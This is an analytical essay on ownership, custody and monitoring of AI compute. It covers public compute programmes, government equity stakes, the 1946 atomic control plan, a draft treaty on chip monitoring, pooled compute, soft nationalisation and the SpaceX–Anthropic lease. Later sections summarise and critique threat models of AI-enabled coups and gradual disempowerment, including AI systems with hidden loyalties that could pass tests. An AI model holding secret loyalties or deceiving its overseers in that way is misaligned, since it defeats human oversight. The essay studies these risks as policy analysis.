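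Existing and planned public compute programmes have a similar purpose. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, names two that pool publicly funded capacity for wide access: the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and the European programme EuroHPC. In 2023 a federal task force put the cost of a full NAIRR at $2.6 billion over six years. America's biggest technology companies spend that much on compute clusters every day and a half, at the rate Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for 2026. The National Science Foundation opened a NAIRR pilot in January 2024 that combines time on government supercomputers with credits that companies donate.

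A California law of September 2025 provides for a consortium to design a public computing cluster, CalCompute, and report by January 2027, but only once the legislature has funded the work. In 2025 the European Commission announced €20 billion for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and its first call drew 76 expressions of interest. Private partners would pay for much of the construction, so public control would depend on the agreement at each site.

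The newest American programme, National Compute, involves little public ownership. It is a platform within the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's science programme. It aims to gather 2 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and has reserved 750 megawatts, according to a Russian technology site's report, *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026). Two gigawatts could power about 1.6 million H100 chips, not counting cooling. Laboratories and cloud companies provide the capacity, and researchers get $100 million in credits to use it. The platform will also test models for government agencies, but developers will still decide whether to deploy them.

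A state could gain control over a frontier system by training one on a public cluster, but whether it kept that control would depend on what it did with the weights. Garrido-Merchán mentions BigScience, a research collaboration that trained openly licensed language models on publicly granted supercomputers. The supercomputers' owners gained no control over copies of the models.

### Objections and replies

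Thierer rejects every form of government ownership, including passive stakes. He argues that officials would end up deciding which companies and technical approaches deserved support, and would choose worse than the market. Several of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago. Sanders's supporters can reply that the bill takes the same fraction of every company above the threshold and so favours none of them. This reply is weaker on investment than on favouritism, because an investor in a company with $190 million in AI sales would know that a little more growth would halve his share.

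Thierer's second objection is that companies would capture their public owner. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who found the Civil Aeronautics Board so attached to the airlines it supervised that he helped abolish it. But the board regulated airlines and did not own them, so the example counts equally against regulation, which Thierer accepts if it applies to everyone.

Ownership does give a government a financial motive to avoid restricting AI companies. The Cato analyst Tad DeHaven, quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, says that a government with a stake in AI companies cannot regulate them neutrally. On the figures from Sanders's office, a $7 trillion fund paying out 5% a year would give each American a little over $1,000 annually. A 10% fall in share prices would then cut that payment by about $100, and a government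 considering a pause in AI development would know this. The bill includes safety among the commission's goals and keeps the shares away from the regulators, but the politicians who appoint both the commission and the regulators would still answer to voters who received the payments.

Thierer's objection about speech is harder to dismiss. He fears that a government with a share in an AI company would pressure it to change its models' output. He points to the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage. The government owned none of those broadcasters, so a state can apply such pressure without shares. But a licence threat is public and a court can review it, whereas a director appointed by the government can make the same request in a private meeting.

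Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* also criticizes the passive version, arguing that a government which shares in the profits will inevitably come to share in the decisions. Sharing in the decisions is Sanders's goal, and Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, complain that critics of public stakes overlook their "civic dividends". Defenders of Trump's version must instead point to terms like Intel's, which give the government no board seat.

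The record partly supports the institute, but Intel is an awkward case for it. Trump called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive days before he announced the 9.9% stake, so his influence came from the presidency rather than the stake.

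## Proposals for international ownership or custody

A government that nationalised every AI developer on its territory would gain no rights over data centres abroad, and other countries would have no say in how it used its own data centres. Some proposals therefore give an international body a role. Much of their reasoning first appeared in a plan for nuclear energy that the US State Department released in March 1946.

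### Why inspectors were not enough

Historians call the plan the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired the committee that asked for it, and David Lilienthal chaired the board of five consultants who wrote it. Lilienthal ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public body that had taken over the dam Henry Ford had wanted to lease. The other four consultants were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives.

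In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected a treaty that would ban nuclear weapons and send inspectors to enforce the ban. Nuclear power and nuclear bombs require mostly the same steps, so a country could do nearly all the work legally and turn to weapons at the end. An inspector who found a uranium plant would still have to work out what it was for.

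Barnard and colleagues also doubted that inspectors could keep up with the people they inspected, because inspectors can't look for a kind of factory they don't know exists. By one estimate, one uranium separation plant would need 300 inspectors. Good engineers would not want the job, and foreigners with special privileges would have to question people of every rank. Each country would also suspect its neighbours of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

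The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and would own and run the refineries and the plants that made material usable in bombs. Countries could still build research reactors and, later, power stations. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which had been treated to make it hard to use in a weapon, and the lease would give the Authority's staff a right to visit.

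International ownership would make an inspector's job much easier. If the Authority alone could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would break the rules, and inspectors would not have to prove what it was for. The Authority's staff would also understand the technology from working with it every day and could choose designs that were easy to audit.

These advantages depended on the Authority running the plants as well as owning them. If it had owned the plants but leased them to national companies, as the fund in the invented case leased its chips, it would still have had to inspect the companies' work.

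### What would happen if a host seized a plant

Any country that hosted the plants could use its army to seize them. Barnard and colleagues conceded that a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. As protection, they proposed distributing the plants and stockpiles so that several countries had similar ones. A country that seized the plants on its territory would then gain no immediate advantage, because its rivals could do the same.

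They also wanted to keep stockpiles small and designs poorly suited to weapons work. They estimated that, under those conditions, a country would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to influence a war. Other countries would see the seizure at once and have that time to respond.

Denaturing, one of the plan's safeguards, drew doubts almost immediately. Twelve days after releasing the plan, the government responded to public questions with a press notice, the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, had gathered some of the project's leading scientists to discuss how much safety denaturing provided.

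### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The United States had the world's only atomic bombs and would have to give up that lead. Acheson's committee expected this to happen in stages but did not say when American bomb-making should stop. It thought the first disclosures of secret information might save a well-equipped rival up to one of the five years it would otherwise need.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented an amended version to the United Nations in June 1946. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, and no great power could veto punishment for its own violations. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first and to keep the veto unchanged.

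Both plans left one side exposed because of the order of their steps. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreign geologists and hand over its uranium while the United States still had atomic bombs. The Soviet Union would also have to trust an Authority in which countries friendly to the United States would probably hold most of the votes. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would disarm before anyone could inspect Soviet mines. The Soviet Union blocked Baruch's plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

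Groups of European states later owned some nuclear plants jointly, but nobody has tried a worldwide authority of the kind proposed in 1946. That proposal's failure is therefore evidence only about how hard it is to get rivals to agree to such an authority.

### Ownership, custody and monitoring

An international body could have three kinds of rights over chips, and proposals for AI often don't distinguish between them. The body owns the chips if it has legal title and can make any decision about them that no contract covers. It has custody if its own staff possess the chips and control access to them, whoever has title. It monitors the chips if it can check how they are used while others own and operate them. The Atomic Development Authority would have had all three rights over the dangerous nuclear plants, but most AI proposals would not give an international body all three.

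### Gathering chips into declared facilities

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They want to stop everyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until somebody knows how to do it safely, which they think could take decades.

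The draft would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Some developers had already exceeded the upper limit by 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models but not retrain them with more than 10^23 operations.

To enforce these limits, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. An undeclared cluster of that size, running at half its maximum speed, could reach the lower limit of 10^22 operations in about a week but would take about two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24.

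Each country would keep a register of its chips and update it every 90 days. The country would give two weeks' notice before moving any chips, and the treaty's technical body would have to approve the move. Inspectors could work on site, install cameras, measure power use and rerun jobs to check that the operator had described them truthfully. They could also require slow connections between chips, which would allow inference but not large-scale training. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

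None of this requires a government or an international body to own the chips. Large data centres could stay where they are under private ownership. Scher and colleagues expect that some smaller clusters would have to move into larger data centres, and that their owners could then use them remotely. The owners would keep title but lose possession, usually to another operator in the same country.

The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's Executive Council. The Council could act only when both agreed, and either could veto decisions of the technical body. The draft allows devices that would let the Council disable chips remotely, but either country could block an order to disable its own chips. Other countries would then have to use sanctions or more forceful measures.

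Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes only monitoring. Whoever had custody of the chips would report how much AI computation the chips performed to a national agency and to an international one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Hardware in the data centres would also report directly to the international agency. That agency and its member states would agree on limits to computation, which the states would make law. The agency could lower the limits as algorithms improved.

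### A joint laboratory

Governments could pool chips, money and researchers in one laboratory that trains the most advanced models for all of them, rather than stop the race to develop them. Scher and colleagues reject this for now because nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system safe, regardless of who employs the researchers. But they include a cautious, globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting the ban they propose.

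A joint laboratory would be the closest AI equivalent of the Atomic Development Authority, because its own staff would do the dangerous work. It could rent chips from another owner, provided that neither the owner nor the host country could interrupt its work, but it would need custody of the machines and the weights. It would also need an exclusive right to train frontier models, because it would be one more competitor if members kept their own national projects.

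Such a laboratory would start with all five powers over its models, but it could easily lose the fifth, the power to keep copies from spreading. Members would want their own scientists inside to make sure nobody was using the laboratory against them, and each additional person with access to the weights could take a copy home.

### Pooled compute outside the United States and China

Most countries cannot build a frontier AI developer. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026), a paper for the Portulans Institute, calls this the "N-2 problem" because only two of the world's N countries can come close to controlling everything that AI needs, from minerals to models.

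García-Herrero and Dutta propose combining regulation with a small amount of shared compute. Countries would buy and govern the compute jointly, as the members of EuroHPC do with supercomputers. García-Herrero and Dutta compare it to a spare wheel, because it would be good enough to keep essential services going if a foreign supplier withdrew. They call the combination of regulation and shared compute "programmable sovereignty".

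One paper grades seven economies on how well they can govern AI and how much of it they can produce. The European Union leads on five of the seven measures of governance but is weak on nine of the eleven layers of production. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips but scores poorly on every measure of governance. The grades are judgements rather than measurements, but they give reasonable support to the idea that these economies could help one another.

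García-Herrero and Dutta accept the objection that a group of dependent countries remains dependent. They claim only that pooled compute would make the dependence reversible, because the group could keep working while it negotiated. In their main example, the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes in June 2026 to restrict two models to American citizens, and the company withdrew them worldwide. More chips would not have restored Europeans' access to those models, because Anthropic held the weights. A pool could have run open-weight models instead, which would have been enough for some services but not all.

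French President Emmanuel Macron took up the idea in September 2026, during a week of United Nations talks on AI. He invited India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to pool computing power and investment in a "third way", according to GZERO Media. By one estimate, European sovereignty in cloud computing and AI would cost close to $600 billion over ten years.

The money offered so far is much less than that. In July 2026 the EU started a programme for at least seven AI "gigafactories" with up to €10 billion of European and national funds, according to El Balad's *ماكرون يدعو أوروبا لتوفير الحوسبة والتمويل اللازمين لمنافسة عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). It hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors.

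At a conference in Paris in December, eight large European companies promised joint projects. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) describes one in which the French developer Mistral and the Dutch machine maker ASML will build computing capacity. Macron said the projects had no timelines or budgets yet, according to UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China* (2026). The two companies would be building this capacity for themselves rather than for a shared pool, so governments would have a claim on it only if they negotiated one.

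| Proposal | Who owns the hardware | Who possesses it | What the proposal needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic Development Authority | The Authority | The Authority's staff, on a host's territory | Ownership and custody |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Its present owners | Data-centre operators, with inspectors on site | Monitoring, and a way to switch chips off |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Its present owners | Its present operators | Monitoring |
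| Joint laboratory | The laboratory or a landlord | The laboratory | Custody of the chips and the weights |
| Pooled compute | The members jointly | An operator in each host country | Access that no supplier or fellow member can cut off |

### When one host takes its share

Suppose three countries pool 100,000 H100 chips, and a joint laboratory trains its models on them. Country A hosts 40,000 of the chips, B 35,000 and C 25,000. The pool legally owns all of them. A's police then take over the data centre on its territory and disconnect it from those in B and C.

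If A was already entitled to 40% of the pool's time, it has gained no computing power. It can now decide alone what its 40,000 chips do, but it can no longer use the other 60,000. A training run that took the whole pool 90 days would take A 225 days. The table compares each country's position if it alone left.

| Country that takes its chips | Time it needs alone | Time the other two need together |
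| --- | --- | --- |
| A, with 40% | 225 days | 150 days |
| B, with 35% | 257 days | 138 days |
| C, with 25% | 360 days | 120 days |

The other two always finish first, which is the balance the 1946 plan was meant to achieve. This balance holds as long as no host has more than half the chips and the remaining hosts can use theirs as one machine. The second condition is doubtful, because training needs very fast links between chips. If B and C had to work separately, B would need 257 days and A would finish about a month earlier. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research on training across separate sites because it could help people avoid inspection, but this restriction would also make it harder for B and C to combine their chips.

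After a seizure of chips, the others might have much less than a year to respond. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, A's chips would reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about seven hours, and C's in about 11. A run of 10^26 operations would take A 29 days, and one of 10^27 would take most of a year. How long B and C have to respond therefore depends on how much training A still has to do.

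That depends mainly on how the weights are stored. If each site has a complete copy, A already has the finished model and can run it, retrain it or give it away. B and C still have their copies but can't get A's back. If A's site has only an encrypted copy and B holds the key, A would have to start from an open-weight model or from scratch. Encryption would protect a copy less if it were already running on A's chips.

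A also needs staff. A small team could probably keep a finished model running, but training a better one would take many of the laboratory's researchers, and those from B and C would go home. Barnard and colleagues similarly wrote that the United States could tell other countries the theory of the atomic bomb without giving them the experience of building one.

A shortage of spare parts would hurt A slowly. If 1% of its chips failed every month and nobody would sell it replacements, it would still have about 35,500 working chips after a year and about 27,900 after three years. Losing software support would also take time to matter, because installed programs would keep working without updates. Chips that needed regular permission to run would be an exception.

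The pool would still legally own everything in A's data centre. That might help it sue A abroad or stop A from selling the chips, but A's police would decide who entered the building.

The actual distribution of chips is much less balanced than in this example. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's high-performance AI compute. Scher and colleagues would leave most large clusters in their current countries, so if the United States withdrew, the other members together would have about a third as much compute as it has. Reproducing the balance of 1946 would require sending most new chips to other countries for years. The draft relies instead on gathering chips in known places, where they are easier to watch and, if necessary, disable.

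### Objections to the treaty

The consultants of 1946 would probably have objected that the MIRI treaty leaves dangerous machines under national control and sends inspectors to watch them. The best reply is that the 16-chip rule gives inspectors the same simple test as international ownership, because any larger undeclared cluster breaks the treaty, whatever its use. The IAEA also monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities without owning them.

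This reply works better for hidden clusters than for declared ones. The same chips in a declared data centre could run a permitted model or train a forbidden one, and this problem made the consultants give up on inspection. Scher and colleagues think inspectors can detect new training much more easily than dangerous uses of an existing model. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for such uses to matter much, but warned that monitoring would become harder as models improved.

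Hidden clusters could still be hard to find. Scher and colleagues expect that governments could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and could probably find those with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. Unlike uranium, chips also become easier to use as algorithms improve. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, 16 chips could do what 432 do now.

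For this reason the draft also restricts research on better algorithms and chips, a measure that Scher and colleagues themselves say is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could check on them through interviews and whistleblowers.

A treaty that lets two governments track chips and question scientists could also help them oppress people. Scher and colleagues reply that without such a treaty, one to ten people might control superintelligence. This reply is strong for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but others will see new surveillance powers with little benefit in return.

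Getting the treaty signed would be the hardest part. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist and that their plan would give up America's lead in AI. They suggest starting with small steps to build confidence and working up to the full agreement. Acheson's committee also planned to proceed in stages, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on which stage should come first.

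## The case that control lies with operators and governments, whatever the title says

In the example of the pooled chips, country A's police mattered more than the pool's legal ownership. Some writers think legal ownership of the hardware generally gives little control over AI, though they disagree about what does.

Suppose the owner of a data centre wins a court order to switch off a model there, and the company that runs the site ignores it. People who think operators have control expect the model to keep running until the technicians decide otherwise. People who think governments have control expect the technicians to give in quickly, because the government can arrest them or cut off the electricity. Others point out that the order would be worthless if the police, who would have to make the arrests, no longer obeyed the courts.

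### Whoever runs the machines

Cruzes, a network engineer, distinguishes legal from operational sovereignty. Legal sovereignty covers jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership, including of data and weights. Operational sovereignty is the ability to monitor the infrastructure, decide what to do, check the decision and carry it out. He infers that a country can hold all the legal rights and still be unable to run an AI system at scale.

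Cruzes divides the infrastructure into four layers. The bottom layer is power, cooling and fibre. Above it are the measurements of what is happening, then the software that makes decisions, then the systems that carry them out. A weakness in one layer limits those above it. For example, if a foreign supplier's software manages a government's data centre, the government may see only the readings the supplier passes on and may need the supplier's system to enforce government rules. He expects most places to achieve only partial sovereignty because they depend on global supply chains.

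He also says that an operator that loses the simulation it uses to test decisions should take only actions that don't increase power use, move work or reroute traffic. Switching off a job would seem to meet this condition, but moving it to another site would not. The operator could therefore still stop a system, even after losing much of its ability to direct one.

The argument's weakest step is the one from running the machines to controlling the AI. Cruzes wants operators to measure electricity, water, carbon and network traffic, but these readings, like a cloud company's billing records, don't show what a model is doing. He also proposes a framework but doesn't test it. He works for Ciena, which makes optical network equipment, but wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

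Supporters of ownership can reply that owners choose their operators. Even Cruzes counts owned fibre routes as a sign of high sovereignty, which suggests that ownership is one way to secure operational control. The argument is less of a problem for supporters of compute governance, because Sastry and colleagues already assumed that control went with possession. It would count against Cruzes if an owner with no staff on site replaced an unwilling operator during a dispute and soon had the machines running as the owner wanted.

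### A chain that nobody holds

Rosenbacke and colleagues doubt that operators have control either. They describe a chain that runs from the model to the compute, the application and the place where someone uses it, and they argue that no organisation controls the whole chain. In their view, people give control away "one delegation at a time". They cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had found AI agents running that nobody had approved, though they call the survey rough, and a vendor of control tools commissioned it.

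Google is nearly a counterexample, since it designs chips, runs data centres and trains frontier models. But it depends on outside chip manufacturers, electricity suppliers and customers.

A larger problem is that a divided chain can make a system easier to stop. If every link is necessary, anyone who holds one can stop the system. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, in which controllers ask each station and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. Dividing the chain therefore weakens the power to direct an AI system more than the power to stop it, provided the developer can't replace the missing link.

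Advocates of compute governance would say that compute is the hardest link to replace. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly agree, and want cloud companies to supply compute only to developers that accept supervision. But they warn that these contracts would bind only willing developers, because a developer facing a costly halt could withdraw or move its work to another jurisdiction.

Someone also has to be prepared to use the power. The Swiss financial regulator had broad authority over Credit Suisse and had raised concerns about it for years. But it never used its strongest measure, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

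The claim that nobody controls the whole chain would lose most of its importance if one party stopped a frontier system everywhere it ran, and kept it stopped, against the wishes of the others.

### The developer or its customer

The same disagreement arises over individual actions an AI agent takes at work. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, asks whether the final decision should rest with the developer or the "deployer", the organisation that uses the model in its own business.

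Suppose a law firm's AI agent is about to send case documents to an outside investigator. The developer can train the model to refuse obviously unsafe transfers, but doesn't know whether the firm has approved this investigator or whether the account is a personal one. The firm can find out, and it must answer to its client if the documents go to the wrong person. Wang concludes that the firm should decide whether to send them.

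Wang gives the developer a different decision, whether to release a dangerous model at all. Developers see evidence of dangerous abilities first, and their customers may have no way to find it. An action that raises both kinds of concern should need approval at both levels.

To support this division, Wang compares official guidance from five jurisdictions. Guidance from the United States, Singapore and Japan gives much of the responsibility to organisations that use AI, the European Union's leans towards developers, and Canada's falls in between. Wang also proposes recording, for each important action, whether the rules allowed it, who approved it and what happened. Wang admits being closer to this design than to most rival designs, which could bias the comparison.

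The argument is about who should decide, but bearing the consequences of an action doesn't give anyone the means to control it. Wang cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. That is a good reason to give deployers more authority, but it is also evidence that many lack it now. When Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide in June 2026, its customers' approval rules could not keep them available.

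A supporter of compute governance could add that neither a developer nor its customer can use a model without compute to run it on. Wang could accept this, because the ability to cut off a model does not help a cloud company decide whether a law firm should send a particular document. Wang says the argument would be weaker if businesses were seen to accept lasting liability for what AI does while preferring to leave the final decision to developers.

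### Orders instead of ownership

Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, expect the US government to take increasing control of AI companies without buying them. They note that the leading developers are American, and argue that the government will want control because AI will matter to national security and the government prioritizes military and technological superiority. They expect it to choose means that are cheaper and less disruptive than ownership. Several of the companies were worth more than $1 trillion in 2024, and officials would fear that a takeover would slow innovation.

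Cheng and Katzke list thirteen groups of measures. The mildest include requiring companies to report on new models. A stronger measure would station a government official permanently at each company, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. The government could also require approval for large training runs, security clearances for researchers, or an off switch that a federal agency controls.

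In a scenario set in 2029, the United States learns that China has developed swarms of AI-controlled drones. The US government then makes AI developers devote resources to military work, puts its own representatives on their boards and requires permits for advanced chips, but the companies keep their shareholders and their machines.

A scenario set in 2035 fits the argument less well. A biotech startup develops an AI technique that makes extremely lethal viruses easy to design. The government buys all the startup's shares, employs its staff and claims the technology. Cheng and Katzke call full nationalisation a last resort, but the scenario suggests that ownership is still useful when the danger is greatest, including for keeping everyone else out.

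Some of the measures are also very mild. Governments sign contracts with companies in most industries and demand reports from them, and nobody calls this nationalisation. If every form of influence counts, the forecast would come true in almost any future.

The weakest premise is that a government will know what to order and whether the company has obeyed. An official posted to an AI company might struggle to keep up with its engineers, just as the consultants of 1946 expected nuclear inspectors to struggle. American orders also have little force against a foreign developer with its own chips.

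Events in 2026 gave the forecast some support. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a confrontation between the US Department of War and Anthropic over military use of AI. The dispute drew public attention to what had been a specialist question of when a government would decide that a frontier developer was too important to leave in private hands. The confrontation shows that a government will press for control over particular uses of AI without owning the developer, but not that it will succeed.

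People who see compute as the main source of control can explain the government's power differently. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by the newsletter writer jhallard, compares frontier developers to heavy industry because they control so much land, grid capacity, generating equipment and computing power. The US government has redirected physical capital before, as it did with medical supplies during the COVID pandemic. On this view, developers obey partly because they can't move their data centres out of the government's reach, whereas a company with only engineers and software could leave more easily.

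This explains only part of the list, since security clearances and limits on foreign travel apply to people rather than machines. In its stronger form, Cheng and Katzke's argument is that orders are enough. That claim would be weaker if an American developer openly defied a lawful order and kept running its best model for months, or if the government repeatedly had to buy companies to make them obey.

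### When machines enforce the law

Governments depend on people to enforce their orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines what could happen if AI replaced those people. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs help from soldiers and officials, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. Sufficiently capable AI systems could remove that obstacle by doing the soldiers' and officials' work.

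Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think a coup could begin in government or in an AI company. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. A company's leader could build secret loyalties into systems that the armed forces later adopted. A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself and gain power by using it for planning, persuasion and hacking.

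A court judgment about a data centre has an effect because police will remove anyone who defies it. If AI systems did the work of police and obeyed one person, owners would keep their property only as long as that person allowed it.

The argument's weakest assumption is that a government would hand over so much of this work before anyone could reliably check whom the systems obeyed. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves recommend auditing for secret loyalties and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. The danger would be much smaller if those precautions worked.

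An advocate of compute governance could reply that a large AI workforce needs many chips, so whoever held the chips could shut it down. This defence is better before a coup than during one, because the plotters would have a strong reason to secure the data centres first. Military robots might also carry their own chips.

If AI systems already did much of a state's military and police work and refused a leader's unlawful orders in a real constitutional crisis, that would be evidence against the argument. Passing a laboratory test would be weaker evidence, because a system with a secret loyalty might also pass.

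### Owners who no longer decide

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that a few people could take control. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues fear that people in general could lose control without a coup or any AI system plotting against them.

One argument is that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, which gives workers money to spend and makes companies compete for them. Governments need citizens' taxes and work, and soldiers who will follow orders. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, so they can pay off powerful groups and give less attention to everyone else. If AI did most of the work, many more states could be in that position.

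People might still be rich under what Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment", in which people receive income from capital or the state but make fewer of the economy's decisions. Suppose people direct all of an economy that produces 100 units. It grows to 1,000 units, of which people receive 300 and AI systems direct 700. People are now three times as rich, and nobody has taken their property, but they direct only 30% of the economy.

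Competition would push companies to hand decisions to AI, because a company whose managers check every decision would lose business to one that lets AI decide faster. Politicians could similarly keep their votes but rely on AI to tell them what laws to pass and what existing law means. The owner of a data centre could keep every legal right over it while depending on AI to explain the options and carry out the decisions.

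The argument assumes that people who hand over decisions will be unable to take them back. Shareholders have long left decisions to managers, yet Rockefeller could remove the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana. Delegation becomes a loss of control when owners no longer understand the business well enough to intervene, or when intervening would ruin it. Kulveit and colleagues give plausible reasons to expect both, but they are making predictions about AI systems much more capable than those that existed when they wrote in January 2025.

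*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of this kind and identifies another assumption they share, that AI progress will be uninterrupted. People who think compute matters most can build on that criticism, because if further progress needs more chips, a government that controls the supply could interrupt it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state may be unreliable, because a government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits would have little reason to interrupt those profits and less need to listen to citizens who asked it to. The compute-first reply is therefore strongest if governments act while they still depend on their citizens' labour and taxes.

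Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision. Rising figures alone would not prove their argument, since owners can delegate decisions and keep the ability to reverse them. The argument would look much weaker if the figures rose for years while owners regularly overruled profitable AI decisions and their companies survived.

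## Contracts between owners of compute and AI developers

Much of the compute behind frontier models belongs to companies that rent it to AI developers, and many of these owners leave most decisions about its use to the developer. Whether an owner can still stop or steer the developer depends on their contract and on how much each needs the other.

### Who owns the chips

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than 70% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google owns about a quarter of the world's total, the equivalent of roughly 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, mostly in the form of TPUs, AI chips it designs itself. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rent abroad.

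In early 2026 Epoch AI listed Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers of rented compute, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's.

These attributions of chips to owners are estimates, and they are informal because many chips involve joint ventures and loans. Epoch AI starts from chip companies' sales. The companies record a sale when they deliver chips to the immediate customer, which may only be assembling servers for someone else. Epoch AI then divides the chips among owners using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports.

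Epoch AI says it aims to describe which companies control compute. But it attributes rented chips to the cloud company, so its 70% figure can't be used to determine whether that company or the developer has more control.

### SpaceX as Anthropic's landlord

Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only large independent developer that owned most of its compute. In May 2026 SpaceX began renting much of that compute to a rival.

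Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of capacity, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. xAI had built it to train its model Grok but had since moved training to the newer, larger Colossus 2. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of delays between the sites and mismatched chips.

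Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that the company reserved the right to reclaim the compute it provides to Anthropic if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". He had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier. Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google Cloud, said when asked about the deal that whoever controls the data centre "really does control the application of artificial intelligence right now" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*).

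The lease soon looked shorter than the first reports suggested. On 20 May, SpaceX disclosed in the prospectus for its share sale that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) noted that either side could leave on 90 days' notice. About a week later, Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease, with 90 days' notice on either side after that. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the chips back.

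Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reported that SpaceX then amended its prospectus to say that the right to give notice began only after the first three months. Three months plus the 90-day notice period is about six months, so Musk's figure of 180 days matches the filing if it includes the notice period. The payments would end in May 2029 if neither party left early.

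On those terms, either company could have left by early November 2026. Neither did, because they had already changed the terms. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares both companies' filings, reports that by October Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity. Neither company could give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other, so the earliest exits moved to early April and the end of May 2027. On 20 November, *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) still described the agreements as running to 2029.

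It remains unclear whether SpaceX has the right to reclaim the compute over harm to humanity. The official announcement did not mention this right, and Roytburg found it unclear whether the contract included it. The terms that Cape Fear Advisors quotes from the two companies' filings include the notice period but nothing about harm. SpaceX did not file the agreements themselves, telling the US Securities and Exchange Commission that they were ordinary business contracts and exempt from filing. Summaries can leave out clauses, so the lack of any mention of harm doesn't prove that Musk was wrong.

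If the clause exists, somebody has to decide what counts as harm. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) assumed that Musk himself would decide, and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

Suppose SpaceX had decided in mid-October that Anthropic's model, Claude, was harming people. Under the right Musk claimed, SpaceX could have demanded the chips back at once, and Anthropic could have gone to court over what "harm humanity" means. Under the ordinary notice clause alone, SpaceX could not have given notice until January and would have had to keep providing the first part of the capacity until about April, but it would not have needed a reason.

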